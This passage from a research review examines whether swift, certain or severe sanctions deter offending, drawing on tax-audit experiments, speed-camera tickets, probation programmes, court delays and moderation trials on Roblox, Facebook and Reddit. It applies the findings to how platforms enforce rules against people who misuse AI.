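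Researchers who study tax evasion have seen similar behaviour and call it the *bomb-crater effect*, after the belief that a second bomb will not land in the same crater. In many laboratory experiments, people evade more tax straight after an audit, either because they think another audit is now unlikely or because they want to recover the fine. Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, found that people lowered their estimate of the risk after an audit if audits were random. They argue that the response also depends on what taxpayers can learn about avoiding the next audit. Most bans for AI misuse are not random, so a scammer who loses an account after posting a certain kind of advertisement learns that such advertisements are risky, and may stop posting them or disguise them better.

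Real taxpayers often become more honest after an audit. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared about 17,000 audited self-employed Americans with similar unaudited people. When a face-to-face audit began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, reported tax rose by an average of 42 per cent over the following two years, compared with 21 per cent when it began after that return. Early mail audits lowered reported tax by 3 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second, while late ones raised it by 26 per cent in the first year.

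So earlier timing was better for one kind of audit and worse for the other. The tax authority did not choose the timing at random. Beer and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they cite a survey in which most people who had been audited by mail said they had not been audited. Similarly, people whose posts a platform removes may not see the automated notice as a punishment.

### Waiting for a tax audit

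Two tax experiments found that people were more honest when they had to wait for the result. In the first, *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012), 52 students in Trento, Italy, each earned 20 euros by solving crosswords. They each owed 6 euros in tax and put as much as they chose in an envelope. Each had a one-in-six chance of being audited, and anyone caught had to pay the missing tax plus twice that amount. Keeping all 6 euros therefore cost an expected 3 euros, so evasion paid on average, as cheating did in the card game.

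For 25 of the students, an experimenter threw a die as they left and immediately opened the envelope if the throw called for an audit. The other 27 went home and came back three weeks later for the throw. To make sure everyone returned, the experimenters kept the students' record books as a deposit.

Of the 25 students who faced an immediate audit, 7 paid in full (28 per cent), compared with 16 of the 27 who had to wait (59 per cent). The odds of full payment were 3.7 times as high among those who had to wait (p = 0.02). Evaders who had to wait also paid more, with a median payment of 4 euros compared with zero for those who faced an immediate audit. But the experiment was small. If two of the 16 students who waited and paid in full had evaded instead, the difference in full payment would no longer have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

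This experiment is more relevant to AI misuse than the card game because evaders left with the money and could spend it during the three weeks before anyone checked, much as a creator can spend advertising revenue before a platform reviews the videos. Muehlbacher and colleagues think the students paid the tax to avoid three weeks of dread. They caution that giving an exact date may have made the audit more prominent than it would be in real life, and that others should replicate the result before anyone bases tax policy on it.

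Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, used a longer game with a much shorter delay. 126 students in Vienna filed taxes in 22 rounds, each time owing 900 units on an income of 3,000. The chance of an audit was about 15 per cent, and a caught evader had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. One group learned after each round whether an audit had taken place, while the other learned this for all rounds only after the last one. The session lasted about half an hour.

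The group with delayed feedback paid 69.5 per cent of the tax it owed, compared with 50.6 per cent for the group with immediate feedback. The bomb-crater effect does not explain the difference, because the gap remained large after excluding the rounds immediately following audits (68.9 against 53.3 per cent).

### Why people were more honest when they had to wait

The gap in Vienna developed over time, as the immediate group grew less honest from round to round while the delayed group remained about as honest as at the start. Everyone faced audits in rounds 3, 12 and 21, so participants with immediate feedback saw 19 of the 22 rounds pass without one. Kogler and colleagues relate this to research on rare events, which finds that people tend to overestimate a small risk when they only read about it and underestimate it when they learn about it from experience.

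The questionnaire afterwards supports this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 9, the delayed group agreed more strongly that the probability of detection was high (4.2 against 3.2), even though both groups had read the same figure. The delayed group was also more likely to give the severity of the fines as a reason for paying (5.3 against 4.1). The delay seems to have worked partly by preventing people from finding out how often they would get away with not paying.

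Learning from earlier rounds cannot explain the result in Trento, where each student made only one decision. Those students must have responded to the prospect of the wait or to the appointment three weeks later. In the card game, everyone had their result before the next chance to cheat, so all four groups could learn the odds equally well. That may be why a late verdict alone made no difference there.

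People can also respond to the threat of punishment without seeing it carried out. Fudenberg and Pathak (2008), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, studied groups whose members could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish those who did not. Players kept cooperating even when nobody could see the punishments until the session ended.

In the Vienna experiment, the delayed group rated the tax authorities as less fair than the immediate group did (4.7 against 6.4) and was more inclined to think that tax cheating can be justified (3.7 against 2.9). In another experiment, Lancee, Rossel and Kasper (2023) found that people declared less honestly after an audit they had reason to consider unfair. The Vienna experiment ended as soon as the delayed group got its results, so it did not test whether its members would have stayed honest. Kogler and colleagues suspect that long uncertainty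 could raise honesty in the short term and undermine it later.

### An older experiment and the search for replications

*Deterrence: A laboratory experiment* (1987) found that the speed of punishment had no effect. The experiment varied the certainty, severity and speed of punishment for male college students. When the experimenters carried out the punishments, certainty and severity had substantial effects. When they threatened punishment without carrying it out, only certainty had an effect.

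Buckenmaier and colleagues call theirs the first controlled experiment on the swiftness of formal sanctions, but the card-game experiment had varied swiftness more than thirty years earlier. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look. In the card game, the cheating rate was 38.2 per cent at the shortest lag and 37.5 per cent at the longest, so an experiment with only those two lags would have suggested that speed makes no difference.

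Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the card game experiment since it came out in 2021, though later studies have approached the subject in other ways. Jaynes and Wilson asked young adults when they would prefer to be punished, but did not observe whether they offended. Dušek and Traxler found that late tickets had no robust effect on how fast drivers drove afterwards. There is better support for the finding that people are more honest while they wait for an audit, which appeared in two countries with delays of half an hour and three weeks. However, Mittone and Kirchler worked on both experiments, so a test by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

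### How the theories fare

Ordinary discounting can explain very little of this. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, a three-week wait makes a fine only 2 per cent less unpleasant, and a wait of a few minutes changes nothing. Discounting therefore predicts almost no difference between the groups in any of these experiments. In Trento, it predicts slightly less honesty with the delay, but honesty was much higher.

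Present bias explains the results only slightly better. If "now" in the card game includes the next round but nothing after it, an immediate punishment should deter cheating more than one three rounds later, and it did. But a punishment five rounds later should deter no better than one three rounds later, whereas people cheated much less when the delay was five rounds. Learning by association doesn't explain this difference either. It also predicts that prompt punishment will teach people not to cheat again, but punished cheaters became more likely to cheat again.

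Dread can explain the Trento result and the low rate of cheating when both verdict and punishment were late, but it explains the rest of the card game less well. Someone who knows the verdict and has to wait for the punishment should dread it, yet this condition had the most cheating. When a late verdict was followed by a prompt punishment, people still cheated at half of the opportunities. This counts against the reply that a one-dollar fine is worrying only while you don't know whether you will have to pay it, because people in this condition also had to wait to find out.

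Buckenmaier and colleagues know of one theory that fits all four conditions, proposed by Baucells and Bellezza in 2017. In this theory, people gradually adjust to an unpleasant event while they wait for it, and the memory of it continues to affect them afterwards. A penalty after a moderate delay can therefore hurt less than an earlier or later one. The card game was not a test of this theory, and a pattern that only just reaches statistical significance is weak support for a theory chosen after the results were known.

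The Vienna result supports the broader idea that people learn their chances of being caught from what enforcers do, but it complicates the case for speed. Prompt feedback also reveals when enforcers rarely catch anyone. A platform that detects 15 per cent of violations and reports each outcome immediately would usually show offenders that they had not been caught.

### From the laboratory to AI misuse

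Participants in these experiments were told the odds of detection, whereas people who misuse AI have to guess them. In the Vienna experiment, participants with delayed feedback also knew that all the results would come at the end, so they could not take the lack of news as a good sign. People who misuse AI do not know when they would hear from a platform, so they may take its silence to mean that they were not detected.

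Withholding a verdict should therefore deter only people who expect one. A university could create that expectation by announcing that it will examine a random sample of essays on a fixed date after term ends. A platform that silently records violations cannot deter users this way until they discover the recording. Game companies that delay bans may deter some players through uncertainty, but only those who have heard of the practice.

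Participants also could not leave and come back under a new name. A suspended card player had to sit through the 60 seconds, and the students in Trento had to return for their record books. A fraudster with disposable accounts would worry much less during the same wait. A student with a degree at stake would probably worry more than the students in Trento, who risked at most 12 euros in fines.

Participants in the experiments also could not reduce their chance of getting caught, except by being honest. Card players cheated by choosing a clearly labelled option, and the computer then determined at random whether they were caught. Real misusers can use a delay to delete files, move money or rewrite a suspicious essay, and a longer delay gives them more time.

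Finally, none of these audits could wrongly convict anyone. A student in Trento who had paid the full 6 euros could forget about the envelope for three weeks. But students who write their own essays still have reason to worry about AI detection software, because it sometimes misclassifies human writing as a chatbot's.

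## Field studies of traffic fines, probation and policing

Studies of ordinary law enforcement follow people who break real rules for their own reasons and who, unlike most laboratory participants, have to guess their chance of getting caught. But researchers rarely control the conditions, so only a few of these studies can isolate the effect of speed. Most of the research compares the certainty of punishment with its severity.

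### Certainty against severity

In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of economic research on crime, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) find considerable evidence that crime responds to the police and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sanctions. Nagin agrees, but adds that almost all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the chance of getting caught, not the later stages of a case. This evidence does not show whether sending a larger share of arrested people to prison would deter anyone. Arrest may deter by itself, because people can lose their reputation or their friends over it whatever the court later decides.

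Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing, and three of them found no deterrent effect. One of the three, by Lee and McCrary, looked at offending in Florida around age 18, when the adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Offending dropped only slightly at that age, and the drop could easily have been chance. Young men do seem to notice the change. In a survey analysed by Hjalmarsson, they put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

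The threat of a long sentence deterred some crime in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. They also estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

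The evidence that police patrols deter crime is stronger. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd chose some of these hot spots at random and roughly doubled the patrols there, and crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. But patrols don't affect all crimes equally. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Most AI misuse is more like fraud, because it happens out of sight.

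Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by being present, a role he calls sentinel, and less by catching offenders afterwards. In the studies he cites, faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has left. Similarly, an AI company that shortens its investigations might not catch more offenders if most reports of misuse reach it weeks late.

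The prospect of being caught afterwards can still deter offenders if they believe it will happen. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, studied a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database. A DNA match may come long after the crime, but offenders cannot change their DNA to avoid it. Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42 per cent. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2 per cent, about three times the typical figure in the review that Entorf cites.

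Reviewers disagree about how speed ranks against certainty and severity. Tyler (2024) places it second, behind certainty, while Andersen (2023), in *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism*, says it appears to be the least important of the three. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence: A Reckoning*, doubt that researchers can consider any of them separately. Every punishment has some degree of all three, so a study of longer sentences measures their effect only at the local levels of certainty and speed. Severity might matter, for example, only once certainty passes some threshold. They conclude that little is known about when legal sanctions deter and call for better theory rather than more experiments.

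### Speed cameras in a Czech town

The speed cameras in Říčany, near Prague, provide the cleanest field test of delay. From 2014 they recorded the average speed of every passing car on five commuter roads, so Dušek and Traxler could follow each car before and after its first ticket. The town sent tickets only to drivers who exceeded the limit by at least 14 km/h. Most owed 900 koruna (about $40), and the fine did not rise for repeat offenders.

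The delay varied for two reasons unrelated to the individual driver. In the first year, police approval came at different times for different cameras, and then a busy fifth camera recorded more offences than the office could promptly process. The 14,250 tickets from this period went out an average of 52 days after the offence, and the slowest took about 100 days. From October 2015 to January 2017, the researchers had the office's software put each day's offences in random order. One employee sent out about a third of the recent cases within four days, while the remaining cases typically waited two to four weeks. This second period produced another 11,250 tickets.

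Drivers slowed down as soon as a ticket arrived. Before that, they exceeded the limit on about a quarter of their trips. This share fell by 10.8 percentage points (44 per cent) in the backlog period and by 8.2 points (34 per cent) in the random period, and it stayed down for the 24 weeks of follow-up. The table gives the estimates for the backlog period, adjusted for differences between cameras, times of year and other conditions.

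| Ticket sent after | Fines paid on time | Fall in the share of trips above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 days | 73.3% | 12.1 points |
| 5 days to 4 weeks | 72.2% | 10.8 points |
| 4–8 weeks | 66.9% | 10.9 points |
| 8–12 weeks | 65.6% | 11.0 points |
| 12–16 weeks | 65.4% | 11.3 points |

A ticket that arrived months late reduced speeding about as much as one that arrived within four weeks. The estimates rule out a loss of more than about a fifth of the effect from such a delay. The fastest tickets seem to have worked slightly better, but fewer than 6 per cent of tickets in the backlog period went out that quickly, and some checks did not confirm the advantage. In the random period, when fast tickets were common, they had no advantage. These results are hard to reconcile with the laboratory card game, where a delay of minutes changed how often people cheated.

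The study follows people who received a ticket, so it measures specific deterrence, not whether slow tickets made other drivers less cautious. The delays also never exceeded about 100 days, while the exam case in Bremen took 21 months after the student received the decision.

Most specialists would have expected a different result. Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists who had published on crime, and 48 per cent thought that swiftness played a major role in deterrence, although more than half knew of little or no evidence. When told that a ticket sent after one or two weeks reduced speeding by 10 points, respondents predicted, on average, a reduction of 15.6 points for tickets sent within four days and 6.6 points for tickets sent after four to eight weeks. The data rule out differences that large by a wide margin.

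### Why delay affected payment but not speeding

Late tickets did make drivers less likely to pay within the 15-day deadline. After a delay of four weeks or more, on-time payment was 5 to 7 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 7 to 9 per cent. The experts had predicted an average drop of 12 points for a delay of four to eight weeks, which was too high.

The split fits Dušek and Traxler's idea of delay as a signal, in which a late ticket makes drivers doubt the office that collects the fines but not the cameras. Payment dropped once tickets were more than about three weeks late and did not get clearly worse after that. This pattern favours the signal explanation over the possibility that drivers were counting on the one-year limit for collecting fines, because payment should then have kept falling as the delay grew. The time limit also cannot explain why tickets sent the day after the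 offence seem to have raised on-time payment by about 4 points in the random period (p = 0.07). Drivers may still have paid late tickets less often because they resented the delay or had forgotten the trip.

Traxler and Dušek (2025), in *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues*, found that a 10 per cent higher fine lowered on-time payment by 1.2 percentage points. At that rate, a delay of four to eight weeks lowered on-time payment as much as raising the fine by about 44 per cent would. An authority that followed Bentham and raised its fines to make up for slow tickets would therefore lose on-time payments because of both the delay and the higher fines.

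The payment result matters for AI misuse when a sanction requires the offender's cooperation. If a platform waits months before asking a creator to correct a misleading video or return money, the creator may well ignore the request. The result does not apply to bans, which need no cooperation.

Faster tickets have another advantage, which Dušek and Traxler call mechanical. A driver who gets a ticket sooner slows down sooner, even if their driving eventually changes by the same amount. The cars in the backlog study passed a camera about once a week on average, and a ticket that arrives 12 weeks earlier therefore prevents one to two speeding trips per car. In the same 12 weeks, an automated account that posts one scam an hour would post about 2,000.

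The drivers stayed cautious, but they kept passing the same cameras. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) uses two long-running American studies of young people to examine perceived risk after an arrest. Those arrested recently thought another arrest much more likely than they had before, while those arrested longer ago had mostly returned to their earlier beliefs. If bans work the same way, a misuser's heightened sense of risk after a single ban may have faded by the time they are tempted again.

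### An earlier draft with a different answer

Dušek and Traxler (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence*, a preliminary analysis of the same cameras. They reported that speeding fell by 18.2 points if the ticket arrived within two weeks, by 15.9 points if it arrived after two to four weeks, and by only 6.7 points if it took more than eight weeks. Tickets that took four to eight weeks did no better than the slowest ones. Dušek and Traxler concluded in this draft that tickets should arrive within four weeks.

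The sharp break at four weeks is probably an artefact. The draft compared each driver's trips in the four weeks before the ticket arrived with those in the 12 weeks after. The "before" period included the offence, itself a speeding trip, only if the ticket arrived within four weeks. Drivers in that sample passed a camera about five times in four weeks, so one extra speeding trip could raise the "before" rate by up to 20 percentage points. Prompt tickets would then seem to cause a big improvement even if drivers responded to all tickets in the same way.

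The 2024 version leaves out the trip that led to the ticket and looks back 32 weeks instead of four. With these changes, the advantage of prompt tickets disappears. Dušek was still presenting the later result in June 2026. A platform that compares users' violations just before and after a warning could easily repeat the earlier version's mistake, because the violation that triggered a quick warning will always fall in the "before" period.

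### Swift and certain probation

The best-known attempt to reduce reoffending by punishing violations quickly is HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), a programme for people on probation. Before HOPE, probationers often knew about a drug test up to a month ahead. Under HOPE, they had to call a hotline every morning to find out whether they had a test that day. Police immediately arrested anyone who failed. A judge heard the case within 72 hours and usually imposed a few days in jail.

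The first randomised trial of HOPE assigned two-thirds of 493 high-risk probationers to the programme and the rest to ordinary probation. After a year, the HOPE group was 55 per cent less likely to have been arrested for a new crime and 72 per cent less likely to use drugs, according to NIJ's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012). Longer jail stays did not lead to fewer violations, and judges made their sentences more uniform after learning this.

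Dozens of similar programmes followed, but a larger trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas did not reproduce the fall in arrests. The table shows its main results, from NIJ's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018).

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
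| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| Any recorded violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Did not pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |

The differences in arrests, convictions and revocations were not statistically significant, but HOPE probationers kept more appointments and paid more of what they owed, so the programme changed behaviour that officers could easily check. The higher number of recorded violations may come from the frequent testing rather than worse behaviour.

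Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations from 18 studies. They found a statistically significant but small average reduction in reoffending (an effect of −0.058, where zero means no difference). Results varied little with the design of the programme or the study, so no version obviously works much better. They concluded that the evidence is too weak to justify continued government funding for these programmes in their current form.

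Even a large effect would not have shown that faster punishment deters violations, because HOPE also made detection more likely, replaced occasional long sentences with short ones, began with a warning from a judge and sent people who kept failing tests to treatment. Suppose ordinary probation punishes one violation in ten after two months, and a new programme punishes nine in ten after three days. Punishment is now nine times as likely, which could explain a fall in violations even if the shorter delay had no effect.

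The disappointing results do not isolate the effect of speed either. Quick sanctions might have helped in the four counties while some other part of the programme did harm. Ordinary probation there may also have been better than in Hawaii, and the evaluators stressed that the comparison depends on existing probation practice.

Some combined programmes do better. In focused deterrence, police warn particular gangs or repeat offenders that any further violence will bring every available penalty, often alongside work with the local community. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found 23 per cent less crime than in the comparison groups. But these programmes also change several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from speed. An AI company that introduced automatic detection and instant suspensions on the same day would have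 the same problem.

### Court delays

Andersen (2020), in *Using a natural experiment to measure the impact of swifter punishment*, studied young violent offenders in Denmark who faced their first prison sentence in the mid-1990s, when a reform shortened their wait for punishment. Faster punishment seems to have increased reoffending substantially. Andersen attributes this largely to age, because offenders went to prison younger under the reform. Dušek and Traxler note that the result combines the effects of ageing, time in prison and deterrence, so it does not show that speed itself encouraged crime.

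Andersen's later study looks at slower courts and defendants of all ages. In 2007 Denmark merged its 54 police districts into 12 and its 82 courts into 24, which caused large backlogs. The average time from charge to verdict rose from around six months to as much as ten, and did not return to its earlier level until 2011 or 2012.

Five years after the charge, court delays had not changed the share of people convicted of another crime. People who waited longer for a verdict committed fewer crimes during the wait but more afterwards, and those who reoffended had more convictions in total. If crime had been measured only up to the verdict, slow courts would have appeared to reduce it.

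The Danish defendants' restraint while they waited resembles the honesty of taxpayers awaiting an audit in laboratory experiments. Andersen suggests that closer attention from the authorities may explain this restraint, though the wait is also stressful. Norwegians waiting to start a prison term have described it as "a sentence before the sentence". Whatever the cause, the defendants and the taxpayers knew that a verdict was coming, unlike a user who doesn't know that a platform is investigating. The Danish delays also grew gradually over several years, so other changes in that period could have contributed to the result.

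Speed may matter more for some crimes than for others. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, compared 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. They measured certainty by the share of crimes the police solved, severity by the average prison sentence, and speed by the time from the offence to the end of the court case. That time averaged 104 days for theft and 126 days for burglary.

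| | Theft | Burglary | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Significant | Significant | Not significant |
| Severity | Not significant | Significant | Not significant |
| Speed | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Abramovaite and colleagues think that deterrence explains some of the variation in theft and burglary. One of their three results for speed is significant, but causation could also run the other way, since a rise in theft can delay court cases. They use a statistical method to address this problem for the share of crimes solved, but speed needs the same treatment. Their measure of speed also covers only cases that reached court, while about 78 per cent of thefts went unsolved.

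Other studies of real cases also have mixed results. Abramovaite and colleagues cite a Dallas study that linked quick arrests to less reoffending, with a weaker link after 30 days, and a study of drink-driving cases in New York that found no effect from the speed of punishment. Dušek and Traxler cite a study that linked slow courts to more crime across Italian regions, and another that found a shorter criminal procedure in the Czech Republic had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

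### From drivers to AI misusers

The speed-camera result should apply best to students because, like drivers, they have a fixed identity and will face the same temptation again. A late penalty can still teach a student that the university checks. But if the penalty takes seven weeks, as the first decision in Bremen did, a student with an essay due every fortnight will have handed in three more by then.

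The evidence from traffic fines applies much less well to fraudsters with disposable accounts. Drivers cannot easily change their number plates, so they learn something from a ticket about every future trip on that road. A banned fraudster may learn only that the old account was too conspicuous.

Delay also benefits many AI misusers more than it benefits speeding drivers. A fine of 900 koruna costs a driver nearly the same after three days as after three months, and speeding in the meantime saves only a few minutes per trip. A ban does not take back what the misuser's account has already earned, so for many AI misusers the delay makes the offence profitable.

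Punishment was also unusually certain in Říčany. The cameras recorded every car, and going 14 km/h or more over the limit normally led to a ticket. A driver whose ticket came late could reasonably conclude that the system was slow but thorough. A late ban from a platform that misses most violations would be much less convincing evidence of thorough enforcement.

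## Experiments with sanctions on online platforms

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomises the delay before a sanction on a live online platform. The effect of delay should be easier to test there than on the commuter roads of Říčany, because a platform can sanction users within seconds and assign sanctions at random to hundreds of thousands of people. The published experiments vary other things, such as the length of a suspension or whether moderators remove a comment at all. They do show how users react to a sanction and how long the reaction lasts, and both affect what a faster sanction could achieve.

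### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Roblox hosts online games that its users build and play together, and almost 80 million people a day used it in mid-2024. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two trials that the company ran for 26 days that summer. All three researchers worked at Roblox. The first trial randomly assigned 511,304 users with their first violation in a month to a suspension of either one hour or one day. The second randomly assigned 262,745 users with their second violation in a month to either one day or three. The trials excluded the most serious offences and anyone under 13, and every case began with a report from another user.

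In the first trial, suspending users for one day instead of one hour lowered the share who reoffended before the trial ended from 27.0 to 25.2 per cent, a drop of 1.8 percentage points, or 6.7 per cent in relative terms. In the second trial, the share fell from 47.2 to 43.4 per cent, a drop of 3.8 points, or 8.1 per cent. Roblox therefore had to lengthen about 55 suspensions in the first trial, and 26 in the second, for one fewer person to reoffend.

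The total number of sanctions in the second trial fell by only 3.4 per cent, while the share of users who reoffended fell by more than twice as much. The longer suspension seems to have made little difference to the most persistent offenders.

Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators, but in the first trial this was true only of the relative reduction in reoffending. The rate fell by 12.6 per cent among users with a clean record (from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent) and by 4.4 per cent among those with five or more earlier violations (from 41.5 to 39.7 per cent). The absolute drops were similar, at 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points, so a platform that can lengthen only a thousand suspensions would prevent about as much reoffending with either group.

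Neither trial varied the delay between violation and sanction. A suspension began when a moderator issued it, whatever its length, so the trials tested severity. Gleason and colleagues suggest shortening the delay as a further improvement, but they did not test this.

### How long the effect lasted

The table shows the share of users who had reoffended by a given day, counted from the start of the suspension. (The rates for days 14 and 21 are higher than the overall ones because many users joined late and Roblox followed them for only a few days.)

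| Day | First trial, 1 hour | First trial, 1 day | Second trial, 1 day | Second trial, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

In the first trial, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 9 per cent after one week and by 3 per cent after three. In the second, the reduction shrank from 12 to 5 per cent. Gleason and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect fades but persists for at least three weeks.

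The rates are cumulative, however, so a gap that opens in the first week stays in the figures even if both groups behave identically afterwards. The groups do seem to have behaved roughly alike after that week. Among users who got through it without reoffending, about 23 per cent of each group in the first trial reoffended in the next two weeks, as did 40 per cent of each group in the second. The comparison is rough, because Roblox could follow only the users from the first few days of each trial for three weeks. The longer suspension may also have left more would-be reoffenders in its group after the first week, which could hide a small lasting effect.

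Incapacitation explains part of the gap in the first week. The count began when the suspension did, so a user suspended for one day had 23 fewer hours to offend from that account than a user suspended for one hour. Users who reoffended took about 11 hours longer to do so after the longer suspension in the first trial, and 12 hours longer in the second. The longer suspensions lasted 23 and 48 hours more than the shorter ones, so postponement alone could explain these differences. Isolating deterrence would have required counting from the end of each user's suspension.

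### Second accounts

After the shorter suspension had ended and while the longer one was still running, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by only 33 per cent in the first trial and 26 per cent in the second. If it had shut people out completely, nobody could have reoffended during that period. Gleason and colleagues think users switched to other accounts.

They could see this because Roblox links accounts that appear to belong to the same person. A platform that tracked only the suspended account would have recorded no offences and might have concluded that the suspension worked perfectly. The linking presumably misses some accounts, in which case the true reductions were even smaller.

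On Twitter, too, suspended users open new accounts even though the platform prohibits it, according to Jiménez-Durán (2021) in *The Economics of Content Moderation*. On Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, a user who switches accounts after a sanction looks to researchers like someone who has left.

Most Roblox players have no money at stake, and their suspensions lasted at most three days. Many of them apparently had another account ready, which suggests that replacing an account can take almost no money or effort, even for people who are not trying to run a business.

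### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

In 2022 Facebook used software to score comments by how likely they were to break its rules against violence and incitement. Above a certain score it hid the comment, so other users saw it only if they changed their settings. Above a higher score it deleted the comment immediately and warned the commenter. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these cut-offs to estimate each measure's effect. Comments just below and just above a cut-off are much alike, so any difference in what the commenters do next should come from Facebook's response. The analysis corrects for exceptions Facebook made on both sides of the cut-offs, for example when users reported a comment.

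The data covered 412 million comments that American adults wrote in English over three months. First-time offenders whose comments fell just short of deletion had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion reduced this number by 0.12, or about half. Over four weeks the reduction totaled 0.19 comments. Most of it came in the first week, and users did not offset it with more violations later.

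Deletion also led these users to write about a third fewer comments in the first week. By the third week the difference was no longer statistically significant. The drop in commenting may therefore explain some of the early fall in violations, but not all of it.

Users who had recently broken the rules also lost the right to post for a day. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left that day out of the count, and violations over the next week still fell by 0.11. Being unable to post that day therefore can't explain the fall, which makes it better evidence of specific deterrence than the Roblox trials provide.

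Hiding comments had no significant effect on what the commenters did next. One likely reason is that Facebook sent the warning when it deleted a comment, whereas people whose comments were hidden may not have noticed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different cut-off. Still, the contrast shows why the enforcement lag has to be measured up to the point when the misuser feels a consequence. If a platform quietly restricts an account within a second but explains the restriction a month later, the user may experience a lag of a month.

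In discussions with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion. Facebook gave them no sign that a comment had been there, so they could not have been afraid of the same treatment. They probably had less to get angry about. Similarly, in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen people for six weeks, and those people's own posts became less toxic.

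This gives platforms another way to mistake a fall in violations for deterrence. If Facebook deletes an abusive comment before anyone has read it, nobody replies with abuse, whereas by the next day the argument has already happened. Faster removal would then reduce violations even if it did not deter the person who wrote the first comment. The software acted immediately in every case, so none of this tested the effect of speed.

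### The hours before removal on Reddit

Human moderators are slower. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, about 40 per cent of removals came more than two hours after the comment. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) used this delay to test whether removal changes what people write next.

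A simple comparison of behaviour before and after a removal can mislead, because people often break the rules when they are angry and then calm down. On ChangeMyView, the share of comments that broke the rules was already rising before the removal, so it might have fallen again even if moderators had not intervened.

Srinivasan and colleagues therefore looked at users who kept commenting while their offending comment was still up. They compared each user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. They then paired each user with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer, and compared that person's comments over the same period. If comments improve only because anger cools, both users' comments should improve equally.

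Users whose comment had just been removed broke the rules less often in their next comment, while their counterparts showed no similar change. The result held for 775 pairs who commented in other discussions and for 1,139 pairs who commented in the discussion where they had broken the rules. Removal had no detectable effect on swearing and no clear effect on how often users persuaded anyone.

So users who had broken the rules kept breaking them at a higher rate until a moderator stepped in, much as the Czech drivers kept speeding until their ticket came. Each hour of delay leaves time for more violations. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare reactions to fast and slow removals, and a fair comparison would be difficult with their data. Moderators may get to the worst comments first, in which case users whose comments were removed quickly would differ from the rest.

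The study also covers only one comment after the removal, and only people who stayed and kept using the same account. Users left the forum at somewhat higher rates after a removal, and Srinivasan and colleagues ask whether a later notice might keep some of them from leaving. This unusual argument for delay makes sense for a community that wants offenders to return, but hardly for a platform dealing with fraud.

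A much larger study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined what Reddit users did after moderation in 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules if a bot had moderated them than if a person had. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally. Speed may also be part of the reason, since bots presumably act faster than volunteers, but the study did not measure it. Bots also handle different cases, more than half of which involve account problems such as being too new to post, but the difference in users' behavior remained when the researchers compared similar violations.

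Compliance was lowest after users had posted harmful or illegal content. In those cases, it varied little with the wording of the moderator's message, and Zhou and colleagues call such violations "stoppable but not easily changeable". Because moderators did not choose their cases at random, the study cannot establish what caused the differences in compliance.

### Warnings and reports on Twitter

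A warning takes fewer resources than a suspension and can go out sooner. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether a warning can work alone. They ran six Twitter accounts that publicly tagged people who used hateful language, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. The messages warned these people that Twitter might suspend them.

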